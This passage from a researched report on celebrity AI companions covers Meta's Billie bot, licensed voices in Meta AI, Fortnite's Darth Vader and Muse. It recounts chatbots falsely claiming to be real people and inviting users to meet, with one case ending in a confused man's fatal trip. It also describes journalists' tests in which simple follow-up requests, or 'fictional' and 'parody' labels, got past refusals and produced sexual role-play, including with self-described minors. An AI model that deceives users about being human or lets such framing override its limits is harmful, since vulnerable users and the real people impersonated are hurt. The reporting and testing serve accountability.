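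The rules on pictures of celebrities were stricter. Meta's image generator had to reject requests for the singer Taylor Swift completely naked or with enlarged breasts. If a user asked for her topless with her hands over her breasts, it could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. A disclaimer would not have made the sexual versions acceptable. Somebody at Meta had considered how users might misuse a famous woman's image and had planned a humorous way to refuse.

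No comparable rule covered the danger that Wongbandue met, because the standards did not restrict bots from telling users that they were real people or from proposing to meet them. A contractor who reviewed the line "I'm REAL" would therefore have had no grounds in the standards to mark it down.

Meta's standards did not forbid bots from claiming to be human, but that omission was not an instruction to deceive people. The bot more likely claimed to be real because the model was staying in character. A model set to be an affectionate woman called Billie will tend to answer as she would, and apparently nobody had made an exception for a user who sincerely wanted to know. Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that the death was avoidable and, given the standards, "essentially, predicted". It is easier to defend the claim that the death was avoidable. Meta's failure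 to forbid the behaviour is not evidence that anyone there foresaw a death, but a rule that bots must admit to being bots when asked would have been short and easy to add to the 200 pages of standards.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that most people have fewer friends than they would like, which would make digital companions a large market. In meetings in 2024, he scolded managers for rolling them out too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the bots boring, according to two people who spoke to Horwitz. Meta did not comment on this. Meta did not charge Wongbandue by the minute, the way Forever Voices charged CarynAI's customers, but it makes its money from advertising, so it also benefits when people spend longer on its apps. Lee thought the surest way to keep people coming back was to exploit their wish for attention and approval.

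Reuters asked Meta about the document in August 2025. The company confirmed it was authentic and removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta left in place the provisions that allowed false information and romantic roleplay with adults. It said it was still revising the standards but would not provide the new version.

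A Reuters reporter also tested the bots four months after Wongbandue's death. Big sis Billie and other Meta personas moved from small talk to questions about the reporter's love life, and proposed themselves as partners unless firmly rebuffed. They often suggested meeting in person and assured the reporter that they were real. Billie suggested a date at a rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan. Unlike the apartment, the bar exists. Horwitz does not say how many chats the reporter held, so the test cannot show how often the bots behaved this way, but it does show that they could do so without garbled messages like Wongbandue's.

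### Whether the likeness, or the bot, was to blame

Horwitz learned of the case from an email claiming that "Meta AI killed my relative", according to the Australian news podcast 7am (2026). His report won wide attention and was part of the work for which he and a colleague received a 2026 Pulitzer Prize (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). It is still essentially the only first-hand account. The *Big sis Billie* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists a single report. The messages are well documented because the family shared them. The account of what happened on 25 March comes mainly from the family, and the local police did not answer Reuters' questions.

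On this evidence, Jenner's likeness did not lead Wongbandue to believe that Billie was real. The bot he talked to did not have her face, and Reuters reported nothing to show that he linked it to her. He invited Billie to visit him "in the United States", which suggests that he thought she was abroad, like his friends in Thailand, and did not take her for an American television star. An Instagram account for the persona, "yoursisbillie", had gone offline by the time The Decoder published *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*, but nobody has reported that he ever saw it.

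Meta created Billie as an affectionate older sister for Jenner to play, and still had the character to use after it dropped her image. The link between Jenner and the later chatbot is fairly loose, because Meta also launched characters that no celebrity played and could have invented Billie without her. The case is therefore weak evidence that famous faces make people trust chatbots. It is better evidence of what can happen to a licensed character once the celebrity is no longer involved.

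The bot's assurances that it was real are a more likely explanation. Julie Wongbandue told Reuters that without them, her father would probably not have expected to find a woman in New York. The order of the messages supports her view. Her father hesitated, repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, and asked for her address only after the bot had said yes.

The bot might have stopped him by admitting that it was a chatbot, even though he ignored everyone else who tried that day, including his wife, his daughter and the police. None of them knew that the friend was a chatbot, so they could not tell him. Only the bot answered his question about whether she was real. Without the address it gave him, he would also have had nowhere to go.

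His illness was probably necessary too. Most people would have noticed the "AI" under the name or doubted an apartment at 123 Main Street. This makes the harm unusual, but he had told the bot that he had had a stroke and was confused, and its behaviour did not change. Ruchika Joshi of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another of Hendrix's respondents, observed that a person's vulnerability can change. Wongbandue had supervised a hotel kitchen before his stroke, and at that time he would probably have realised that Billie was not a real person.

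The fall is the hardest part of the death to blame on the chatbot, because an old man can trip in the dark on any evening. Horwitz told Hendrix that the death "unquestionably" involved a lot of bad luck. But the invitation was why Wongbandue was out at nine at night, hurrying for a train with a suitcase. Horwitz added that when a company offers something to three billion people, a few tragedies will follow. Bad luck may explain why this man fell on this night, but it is a poor defence for a company that could expect some of its users to be confused.

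Mahari thinks cases like this are hard for the law because the injury comes from what the user does offline, not directly from the conversation. He would rather regulate how companies design companions than rely on liability after someone is harmed. How far either could apply to Jenner as licensor is a separate legal question, and little in the reported facts suggests that she could have prevented the death.

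Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people. It did say, correctly, that the bot was not Jenner and did not "purport to be" her, but Wongbandue had not asked whether the bot was Jenner. A representative for Jenner declined to comment.

His wife and daughter said they are not against AI. Linda could see the value of a digital companion for depressed people her age, but not why Meta's characters had to flirt. Julie understood that a company might want to hold a user's attention to sell something. "But for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane," she said. The family said they had come forward to warn the public. Reuters did not report a lawsuit by the family.

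The changes Meta has announced since then are for teenagers. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to Zuckerberg to demand the company's internal guidelines and called for an investigation, mainly on behalf of children. At the end of August 2025, Meta said its bots would no longer have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025).

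In January 2026 the company went further and paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built versions for them. *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported the pause shortly before a trial involving Meta was due to begin in New Mexico. Adults kept their access, and neither of Meta's changes would have applied to a 76-year-old man. Mahari had warned in August that lawmakers would concentrate on age limits and leave adults with little protection.

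## Licensed celebrity voices in Meta AI and Fortnite

While Meta was closing down its celebrity characters in the summer of 2024, it was negotiating with actors to use their voices alone for Meta AI, the general assistant in its apps. It reportedly assured the actors that it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations. Seven months after the voices launched, a newspaper reported that it had found Meta AI using them in such conversations, including with users who said they were underage.

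Three weeks later, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its video game *Fortnite*. James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the *Star Wars* films, had died in 2024, and his family approved a clone of his voice. Players got it to swear within an hour and a half. In both cases, the people behind the voice had been led to expect decent behaviour from the bot, but the promise was not enough to ensure it.

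### Five voices for one assistant

*Meta bids millions for celebrity voices in AI race* (Shaw, 2024) reported in August 2024 that Meta had offered millions of dollars to Hollywood stars who would let it record their voices and put them to use. Meta was hurrying to finish before its Connect conference in September. People familiar with the talks said the company had discussed using the voices for a digital assistant or a chatbot that acted as a friend.

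The talks stopped and started many times over the terms of use. Meta wanted the right to use each voice in many ways, for a fixed period, on a single project, but the actors' representatives wanted stricter limits. TheWrap's *Meta Offers Millions to Awkwafina, Judi Dench, Keegan-Michael Key* summarises New York Times reporting that Meta's proposal covered Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and its augmented reality glasses. Shaw's sources said that SAG-AFTRA, the main American actors' union, had already agreed terms with Meta.

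Meta launched the voices on 25 September. CNN (2024) reported that users could have Meta AI speak as John Cena, Judi Dench, Kristen Bell, Awkwafina or Keegan-Michael Key, or choose a computer-generated voice. Levin (2024), in *Dame Judi Dench could be your next AI voice assistant*, described the contracts as worth several million dollars each. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) put the deals at "up to seven-figures". Neither article gives a figure for any one actor.

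The Wall Street Journal reported the assurance about sexual content, citing people familiar with the matter. Nusca (2025), in *Meta changes AI chatbots*, writes that the contracts themselves restricted such use. The difference would matter in court, because a clause is easier to enforce than something said during negotiations, but the contracts are not public.

At the launch, the Hollywood reporter Matthew Belloni guessed that the actors could leave if the bots went off brand. The filmmaker and former actress Justine Bateman described the technical risk fairly exactly when she told Levin that she would never give her voice away "such that it can say anything to anybody".

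### Hundreds of test conversations

Jeff Horwitz, who later reported Thongbue Wongbandue's death for Reuters, wrote the *Journal*'s article. The *Journal* had learned that Meta employees in several departments were worried about the company's bots. Over several months from January 2025, the newspaper's testers posed as people of different ages and held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and with chatbots that Meta's users had created. Some used Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and some began by stating their age and school grade.

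The bots engaged in sexual role-play, including with accounts registered to minors. They did so just as readily in the celebrity voices, and one test with a self-described 14-year-old used Cena's. Meta AI often refused or tried to steer younger users to something innocent, but testers could regularly get round these refusals with a simple request.

Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use AI companions. A spokesman said the use described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Meta has a point about frequency, because testers looking for failures will find more of them than ordinary users do. The newspaper also published neither a failure rate nor the number of chats that used a celebrity voice, so the test can't show how many real teenagers had such conversations.

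The tests are still good evidence of whether Meta kept its reported promise to the actors to prevent this use, because the testers needed no special access or technical skill to produce it. Meta's own staff had found much the same thing. One employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts even when told the user was 13.

Meta's product staff had also tried to nudge people away from companionship and towards planning holidays, discussing sport and getting help with history homework. According to people familiar with the work, most people who used Meta's AI personas wanted companionship anyway. A voice licensed for an assistant may therefore come to be used for a companion without anyone renegotiating the licence.

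After the *Journal* shared its findings, Meta barred accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI and sharply reduced the assistant's ability to hold explicit audio conversations in the licensed voices. Adults could still engage in "romantic role-play". In tests shortly before publication, Meta AI often allowed it with users who said they were under age, so the new protection seems to have depended mainly on the age given at registration. Information Age later reported that the licensed voices were still available.

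Politicians responded on behalf of children. Republican senator Blackburn and Democratic senator Blumenthal (2025) asked Meta for documents on how it had decided what the bots could do. A month later, the offices of 28 state attorneys general sent Meta six questions, including whether it had removed safeguards and whether it would stop sexual role-play with minors (South Carolina Attorney General's Office, 2025). Both letters mentioned the celebrity voices, but neither asked what Meta had promised the actors. That October, Meta extended its limits for teenagers' Instagram accounts, modelled on the American PG-13 film rating, to their AI chats (Fortune, 2025).

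### Why the promise did not come with the voice

Meta AI's celebrity voices presumably worked as CarynAI's did, with a voice model reading out whatever the language model wrote.

```
User's words --> language model --> written reply --> voice model --> audio
                      ^                   ^
              training and            filter on
              instructions            the text
```

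The voice model only pronounces words in Cena's voice, and it will read an obscene message as fluently as a weather forecast. It can't learn from his recordings what he would refuse to say. This is consistent with the *Journal*'s finding that celebrity-voiced bots produced obscene messages just as readily as other bots.

Limits on content have to apply before the voice model reads a reply aloud, and developers can set them in three main ways. They can train the language model to avoid certain material, which affects every user and every voice. They can add a standing instruction, which is quick to change but which a persistent user can sometimes get around. Or they can run a filter that checks each written reply and blocks any that break the limits.

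A filter suits a promise made to particular actors because a company can limit it to conversations that use a licensed voice. Meta later treated the licensed voices differently in this way. It could presumably have done so at launch, so it is hard to blame the failure on the technology available at the time.

Meta had also loosened its general content rules. Mark Zuckerberg complained that its bots were too cautious after a 2023 contest at Defcon, a hacker conference, where Meta's chatbot was harder to provoke than its rivals but also duller. The company then made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play, according to people familiar with the decision. The *Journal* does not give an exact date for the exception. If it came before the voice deals, Meta's assurance to the actors already conflicted with its own content rules.

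A famous voice can also influence the text. When asked, the bots spoke about romantic encounters as characters the actors had played, including Princess Anna, Bell's role in Disney's *Frozen*. The voice model could not have introduced Anna, so either the language model had information about whose voice it was using or the testers supplied it.

Bell could license her voice to Meta, but Disney owns the character Anna. Disney said it had never authorised Meta to put its characters in inappropriate scenarios, and demanded that Meta "immediately cease this harmful misuse of our intellectual property". Its spokesman called the possible exposure of minors disturbing. Disney had more freedom to complain than the actors, who may have been bound by confidentiality. Representatives for Cena and Dench did not respond to the newspaper, and Bell's spokesman declined to comment.

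The *Journal* does not report whether Disney's demand led to any of the changes. Meta made them after receiving the test results and may have acted on those alone.

### Darth Vader joins the squad

On 16 May 2025 Epic added Vader to *Fortnite* as an opponent whom players could recruit to their squads. Squad members could then take turns talking to him by pressing a button. According to Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and ElevenLabs' voice model Flash v2.5 converted them to speech.

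In 2022 Jones signed an agreement that allowed Lucasfilm, the Disney-owned studio behind *Star Wars*, to make digital replicas of his voice for future uses of the character, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Replica*. That year the Ukrainian firm Respeecher recreated his younger voice for a television series.

In a television series, people approve the dialogue before the audience hears it. The *Fortnite* character generated its lines live, and it is unclear whether the 2022 agreement was meant to cover this. The family's approval matters because it covered this particular use. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) found the result disrespectful regardless of what rights Jones had signed away. The family said he had always wanted fans of all ages to keep experiencing Vader's voice.

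Epic seems to have prepared more carefully than Meta. It told Game File that its team had written instructions and filters to stop harmful replies (*AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*). Someone who inspected the game's code found bans that covered sexual and romantic language, politics and negative remarks about bodies, among other things. Disney said children under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent if that was higher, needed a parent's permission. Players could report anything Vader said.

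The feature went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time. By 8.30, people were sharing a clip in which a streamer swore at Vader while asking what he ate, and Vader repeated the swear words to disapprove of them. About forty minutes later, another player posted a video of the bot using an anti-gay slur. The player had apparently asked about slang for an ordinary object, and one such word is also a slur.

Neither trick required Vader to be hostile, and in the first clip he was defending good manners. A model can follow rules about subjects and attitudes and still repeat a forbidden word while quoting, explaining or condemning it, which is a familiar problem with such rules. A filter that blocks particular words regardless of context would probably have caught both. Epic did not explain how its fix worked.

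At 11.19 a.m. Epic announced that it had corrected the swearing. It told a reporter that it had done so within 30 minutes of the incident, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. Epic may have made the fix before announcing it, but the public record shows only that the fix came within about four hours and twenty minutes of the launch. Epic said it had also corrected the reply containing the slur.

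Other remarks broke no rule. In one clip, Vader stood beside a Jeep, which was in the game under an official licence, and told the player that the Force was a far more potent ally. Jeep's owners may not have minded, but they could not have foreseen the remark from a list of banned subjects.

Epic also had Vader leave the squad of anyone who repeatedly tried to make him break the rules, and that player could not recruit him again during the session. Epic had little reason to prolong such conversations, because it didn't charge for them and each reply probably cost it money. CarynAI charged a dollar a minute, so it earned more from longer conversations.

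### The union's complaint

On 19 May SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary, with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles disputes between unions and employers. SAG-AFTRA said that other actors had previously imitated Vader's voice in video games, and that the company had replaced such work without giving the union notice or bargaining over terms. The charge was not about the swearing, and the union said it celebrated the right of members and their estates to control digital replicas of themselves. Proskauer, a law firm, also saw the dispute as more about process than technology.

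The family's consent could not resolve this complaint, because an estate that permits the use of a dead actor's voice can't bargain on behalf of the living actors who would otherwise have had the job.

The union appears to have dropped the charge. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) reported its withdrawal at the end of July, relying on posts on X and noting that neither the union nor Epic had confirmed it. The timing makes the report believable, because earlier that month members had ratified a new video game agreement that ended a strike of almost a year. The agreement covered Llama Productions, according to Comics Beat, and Windows Central's *SAG-AFTRA video game actors approve new agreement* (2025) lists stronger protections on AI among its gains. No ruling on the charge has come to light, so the case left open whether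 an employer must bargain before it uses a dead performer's voice.

Epic later turned the technology into a tool for people who build their own games in *Fortnite*. Palumbo, in *Fortnite UEFN Gets AI-Powered NPC Conversations*, reports that the April 2026 version again used a Google model for the text and ElevenLabs for the voices. Epic's new rules barred creators from making characters that give medical or mental health guidance, or that act as a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion. Creators who broke the rules could lose their accounts. Epic thus banned a use that Meta had allowed as an exception. The tool was still experimental and creators could not yet publish games with it, so the rules had not been tested with the public.

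### Private chats and public play

| | Celebrity voices in Meta AI | Darth Vader in *Fortnite* |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Meta, on its own assistant | Epic, with models from Google and ElevenLabs |
| Who had licensed or approved the voice | Five living actors | Jones in 2022, and his family |
| Who could hear a bad reply | Usually only the user | The squad, and anyone watching a stream or clip |
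| Who exposed the problem | Meta's staff internally, then a newspaper | Players, on the first morning |
| Time from launch to correction | At least three months | Under four and a half hours |

Epic corrected faults faster than Meta, apparently because it controlled the instructions and filters around Google's model and did not need Google to retrain anything. It was quicker even though it depended on two suppliers and on the goodwill of Disney and the Jones family, while Meta could change the model, the filter and the choice of voices without asking anyone.

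The partners may have helped, since Epic had licensed Darth Vader from Disney and had to answer to it. Nothing in the reports shows that Disney or the family intervened that morning, though, and Epic also had its own reputation to protect.

Having an audience probably made more difference. *Fortnite* players talk in front of one another, and streamers earn attention by posting the most embarrassing things a bot says, so Epic got extensive free testing from people eager to publish the results. Meta's conversations were private. A teenager who has had a sexual conversation with a chatbot has good reason to keep quiet, and the actor whose voice it used never hears it. Finding the problem took employees willing to talk and a newspaper willing to spend months testing.

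The faults also differed. Swear words are easy to define and nobody at Epic wanted Vader to use them, so the fix was consistent with the product's purpose. Meta wanted its bots to flirt with adults, so it had to separate permitted from forbidden role-play by age, voice and how far the conversation had gone. That is harder to engineer, and it means reversing part of a decision the chief executive had pushed for. The comparison therefore doesn't show that public products are always corrected within hours.

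### Terms that would have helped

A licence can require a company to limit what its model does and to prove that the limits work, though it can't control the model directly. Some US states now regulate contracts for digital replicas, but liability for breaking such a contract is a separate matter. The Meta AI and Fortnite cases suggest four practical terms for these licences.

Meta and the agents fought over the scope of the licences, mostly by listing apps, uses and periods of time. Those lists would not have prevented the failure, because all the reported role-play took place on Meta's own apps, where the voices were allowed. A useful clause would also have described the conversations in which the voice could not be used, such as any sexual exchange and any exchange in which it played one of the actor's film roles. It would have said whether the limit applied to adults as well as minors.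 It would also have covered later changes to the assistant, because an actor who approves a cautious model in September may find their voice used for a less restricted one by spring.

The second term is testing before release, in the licensed voice, by people trying to make the chatbot fail. The *Journal*'s method would serve quite well as a specification: it used accounts of different ages, testers who stated their age, and repeated attempts after a refusal. Hundreds of test conversations would cost very little compared with a fee in the millions. A few testers swearing at Vader would probably have found Epic's first problem in an afternoon. The deployer would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the language model, and the licensor would need to see the transcripts, because the company's own certificate would be little better than its original assurance.

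Access to logs is harder to arrange. An actor needs some record of what the voice has said to tell whether a company is keeping its promise, but users have a strong claim to privacy, especially in the conversations that matter most here. Disney said that Epic stored neither the audio nor the transcripts of conversations with Vader. That was a sensible protection for children, but it left players' own recordings as the best evidence of the bot's behaviour. Caryn Marjorie, by contrast, read her fans' private messages. A workable compromise might be to give the licensor test transcripts and counts of blocked replies and complaints, while keeping users' conversations private.

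The last term is a right to have the voice switched off while both sides argue. Belloni assumed that the actors had a right to stop, but leaving the contract would take longer. Epic changed a live product in a morning, so a one-day deadline seems reasonable. The clause should also require the company to delete the voice model, because Forever Voices kept running its copy of Marjorie after she had left.

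Even removing a celebrity's voice quickly protects the actor more than the user. If Bell had withdrawn her voice in January 2025, Meta AI could have continued the same conversations in Aspen, its default voice, and a 13-year-old would have been no safer.

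## Celebrity companions made without permission

The actors who voiced Meta AI had agents to negotiate terms, and James Earl Jones agreed to replicas of his voice before he died. Many other celebrities have been made into AI companions without being asked. A Beijing court heard a case about one such companion, publicised in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In August 2025 Reuters reported dozens of them on Meta's platforms, and in November 2026 an adult performer found that Meta's newest assistant would play her in a sexual scene.

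### The companion in the bookkeeping app

A Shanghai company ran a phone app for tracking personal finances that also let users chat with an "AI companion". Users chose its name, its picture and its relationship to them, such as boyfriend, brother or son. Many picked the same well-known man, whom the published documents call only by his surname, He. Mr He had not agreed to this, and he sued.

The fullest English account of Mr He's case is in the Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories*. Users supplied nearly everything that made the companion recognisable as Mr He. They uploaded photographs of him for the profile picture, then added lines of text, more pictures and animated clips that suited the character. The app called this "training" the companion. Some users also helped review the submissions.

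The company's software turned this material into a companion by screening and sorting the submissions into a stock of replies. During a chat, the app chose from these replies based on the subject and the character's personality, and sent the user pictures of Mr He and flirtatious lines, according to a later summary by the Beijing Internet Court (2025). One algorithm grouped the versions of Mr He by relationship, and another recommended him to other users. The app was much simpler than CarynAI, since it apparently had no language model to compose new sentences.

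The company argued that it only provided a technical service, since users had set up the character, uploaded the pictures and done the training. Its user agreement prohibited them from infringing anyone's rights, and the company had deleted the Mr He companion when he complained.

That defence can work for a host. In another case in the same collection, the court cleared a video app that had deleted a user's 13-second clip after receiving a valid notice. The companion app lost because the court did not regard it as a host. The company had built its own purposes into the rules and algorithms, which directly determined whether the app's main function worked. It had designed the product to get the companions' faces and words from users. In the Supreme People's Court's summary, translated by China IP Law Update, the design "encouraged and organized" the uploads. The Beijing court therefore treated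 the company as a provider of content, with a provider's liability. It also reasoned that a software developer is better placed than an ordinary user to get permission for commercial use.

The ruling does not make every website liable for what fans post on it. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* includes a case about two virtual characters invented by a studio and its partners. A former employee of one partner sold digital models of the characters on a website without permission. The court held the seller liable but not the website, after considering how far the site had intervened in the content and whether it had earned money directly from it. Under that test, an app that sorts the uploads, writes the rules for using them and recommends the result is much more involved in the content than a marketplace is.

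The court found that the company had infringed Mr He's specific rights to his name and likeness, as well as his general right of personality, which protects a person's dignity and freedom and covers what the specific rights leave out. The specific rights easily cover the use of his photograph on a profile, but they are less suited to strangers deciding that he is their son, choosing what he calls them, and having an experience that feels like contact with him. Davidson and Ng (2026), in *Beijing Internet Court Published Model AI-related Cases*, describe the infringement of his name and image rights as a replication of his "overall personality".

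The company had to apologise publicly and pay 203,000 yuan, a little over $30,000, for his financial losses, legal expenses and distress. It appealed and then withdrew the appeal. In April 2022 the Supreme People's Court published the case as one of nine to guide judges on personality rights under China's new Civil Code, according to China Daily's *SPC releases typical civil cases on personality rights protection* (2022). Such cases carry authority, but Chinese courts do not have to follow them the way American courts follow precedents.

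The award is roughly a hundredth of what each of Meta's voice actors reportedly received. The comparison is imprecise, because Mr He's market value is unknown and a profile picture in an accounting app is worth less than a film star's voice in a global assistant. Still, an award this small would give a large company little reason to ask permission first.

The judgment protected Mr He but did not address users' welfare, which Chinese regulators have since taken up separately. Five government bodies issued rules on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026 and place particular limits on systems that keep up an emotional exchange. The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) say in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that these rules treat the power of human-like behaviour to draw people in as the central risk. The internet regulator has also published a draft on digital virtual humans.

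### Taylor Swift as a "parody"

Mr He's companion required a lot of work from its users. By 2025 a language model could do most of that work, and Meta had given the public a tool for creating characters. Jeff Horwitz's Reuters report *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* appeared in the same month as his account of Thongbue Wongbandue's death. It described dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used, without permission, the names and likenesses of stars including Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez.

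Users had made many of the bots, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, two of Swift and one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. Meta said she had created them for product testing. The figures displayed on her chatbots added up to more than 10 million interactions with users. That total includes characters she had invented, so Swift's share is unknown, and it counts exchanges rather than people. Even so, a test on that scale is hard to distinguish from a public release. However a court might treat the bots that users made, Meta could hardly blame users for the ones its own employee made.

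Reuters tested the bots for several weeks. The bots often insisted that they were the real actors and singers, routinely produced sexual messages and images, and often invited the tester to meet. One of the employee's Swift bots suggested the singer's Nashville home and her tour bus as places to meet.

Big sis Billie gave a made-up address, but Swift has a real home, and a fan who believed the bot's invitation might go there. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, pointed out that stars already have trouble with stalkers, and that a companion that looks like a star and claims to be them could make obsessive people worse. Reuters did not report that anyone had turned up at a celebrity's home because of a bot. But the celebrity is also at risk, and gets no warning that the conversation has taken place.

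Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. Reuters found that many had the label but some did not.

The "parody" label was a poor fit even where Meta used it. A parody normally makes fun of its subject or comments on it, but the reported chats did neither. They offered users a flirtation with Taylor Swift. The label also doesn't make clear that the user is talking to a machine, which is what users most need to know. People have long written parody accounts on social media, so a user could read "parody" and still think a person was typing. A bot that insists it is the real singer also contradicts its own label, much as Billie's "I'm REAL" contradicted the notice at the top of Wongbandue's chat.

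Even perfect labelling would not have resolved Swift's objection, because informing users does not obtain the star's permission. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, doubted that the bots were different enough from the originals to escape California's law on the commercial use of a person's identity. As Stone explained Meta's policy, the company allowed otherwise prohibited bots if they were labelled "parody", though the label did not change the likeness.

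Meta also let users publish bots of child celebrities, including a 16-year-old film actor. Stone said the company's tools should not have produced any pictures of child celebrities, as this bot had. He blamed the intimate pictures of adult stars on a failure to enforce Meta's policies, which do generally allow images of public figures.

Meta took down the employee's bots shortly after Reuters began trying them, and it deleted about a dozen bots, labelled and unlabelled, shortly before the article appeared. Stone declined to comment on the deletions. Reuters did not report that any star had got a bot removed. Hathaway's spokesman said she knew people were using Meta's and other companies' AI to make intimate images of her and was considering her response. Representatives of Swift, Johansson and Gomez declined to comment or did not answer.

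Two years earlier, Meta had paid celebrities to use their faces for characters with other names. Swift was paid nothing for the companions on its platforms that used both her face and her name.

### A double made during the conversation

Mr He's companion and the Swift bots were finished products, listed under a name where other people could find them. Muse, Meta's assistant launched on 8 September 2026, does not need a listing. It is an AI agent that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Pearl (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* that Muse had topped the American iPhone download chart and that a trial feature let it make phone calls for its users.

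In October a reporter for *Wired* got Meta's AI, Muse, to write sexual messages. Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts defended this, saying that adults could choose such conversations for themselves. Loupia (2026), in *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos*, reported that performers who sell adult material then complained of a double standard, because Meta kept restricting their Instagram accounts. Another spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, replied that an adult's private conversation with an AI is different from promoting a service on a social network. 林 (2026), in *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣*, gives both spokespeople's statements.

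Clayton's distinction is reasonable, because what one adult reads in private affects other people less than what a performer posts to a network that teenagers also use. But it depends on the user being the only person involved.

Vanniall, one of the performers who had complained, then tested what Muse would do with her identity. Fans had told her that they "practiced" talking to her with chatbots. In *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People*, Cole (2026) describes the test, which Vanniall ran with some helpers, posing as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention. At a real convention, a drunken fan had kept trying to take her to the bathrooms after she refused, and he let go only when she mentioned security. She wanted to see whether Muse would stop a scene like that, and what it would tell the man.

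Muse agreed to play Vanniall in a friendly meeting but refused to portray her as a woman who never says no. It also refused to infer from her professional work what she would accept from a fan in private, replying, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." That is a sound rule, but Muse was still willing to play a "fictional" version of Vanniall who was identical to her. It then wrote an explicit encounter at the convention in which this double agreed to everything and encouraged the fan to go further.

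The label "fictional" had the same effect here as "parody" did on Meta's other platforms. In each case, the label took the copy outside a rule that protected real people, though everyone could still see who it was. A limit that depends on what the user or the company calls the character will fail in this way. The safer test is whether people would recognise the person. The Beijing court came close to this test when it considered Mr He's name, face and manner together.

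Cole repeated the test with herself as the subject and got a similar result, according to 404 Media's *'Way more terrifying than I expected'* (2026). She is a journalist, so the fault was not limited to adult film performers. The two tests show that Muse's refusals could be overcome with only what Cole called "light prompting", but not how often this happens.

Cole (2026) recounts in *Meta Grants More Freedom to Chatbots Than Sex Workers (with Vanniall)* that Muse later stated it had crossed a major line. This is weak evidence of how the scene came about, because the statement was composed afterwards and chatbots readily agree with people who accuse them. The early refusals are more informative, since they suggest that Meta had given the system some rule about real people's consent and that the rule was too easy to get round.

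Vanniall had two objections. Her schedule is public, so people know where to find her, and a fan who had rehearsed with Muse might turn up expecting her to behave like the woman in the transcript. She also thought the software was teaching fans bad lessons. She had played a man who asked how to talk to women, and the double never suggested that he stop. "Women aren't like this, no one is like this," she said. Robert Brooks raised a similar worry about CarynAI and teenagers in 2023.

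Meta's known statements on sexual conversation with Muse date from October, before the test, and do not cover the imitation of real people. According to 林's summary, the service's terms require users to be 18 or over and ban intimate images made without consent and violations of other people's privacy. The summary includes no specific rule about playing a real person in text. In the December account, Cole does not mention a fix but reports that Vanniall's Instagram and Facebook accounts have faced more restrictions than ever since she spoke up. She was already appealing against restrictions before the test, so the timing does not prove retaliation.

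### With a licence and without one

Users who flirted with an unlicensed Taylor Swift companion could have had much the same experience with a licensed celebrity companion. CarynAI and the John Cena voice in Meta AI were both licensed, and both held sexual conversations.

A licensed companion may resemble the star less than an unlicensed one does. In 2023 a Meta representative told Fortune that the similarities between Meta's licensed characters and the stars were limited and mostly physical. Fortune found that Bru, who had Tom Brady's face, seemed to have no information about Brady's own line of snacks, and that MrBeast's character was equally unhelpful about MrBeast's chocolate. The unlicensed bots claimed to be the stars themselves. A company that needs a celebrity's signature has to agree on how closely the character will match the person, while someone who copies without permission can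 use the whole identity and usually has a strong incentive to do so.

| | Who created the copy | What ended it | What the person copied received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr He in the bookkeeping app | Users, with the company's tools | The company deleted it after his complaint | An apology and 203,000 yuan |
| Taylor Swift on Meta's platforms | A Meta employee, for two of the bots | Meta removed those two after a reporter began testing | Nothing reported |
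| Vanniall in Muse | The assistant, during a chat | No reported change | Nothing reported |

The simplest harm to performers is lost income. A fan who can get a copy of a performer from a general AI assistant has less reason to pay for a licensed twin such as Lily Phillips's. Vanniall complained in *Wired* that Meta could make money from sexual conversation while restricting the adults who earn their living from it.

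Control matters more in her case, because no fee would have persuaded her to agree to the scene that Muse wrote, sex on a convention floor, which she said "can not and will not ever happen". Phillips can at least tell the company behind her twin what it must refuse, whereas Mr He had no say in whether he was cast as a boyfriend or a son.

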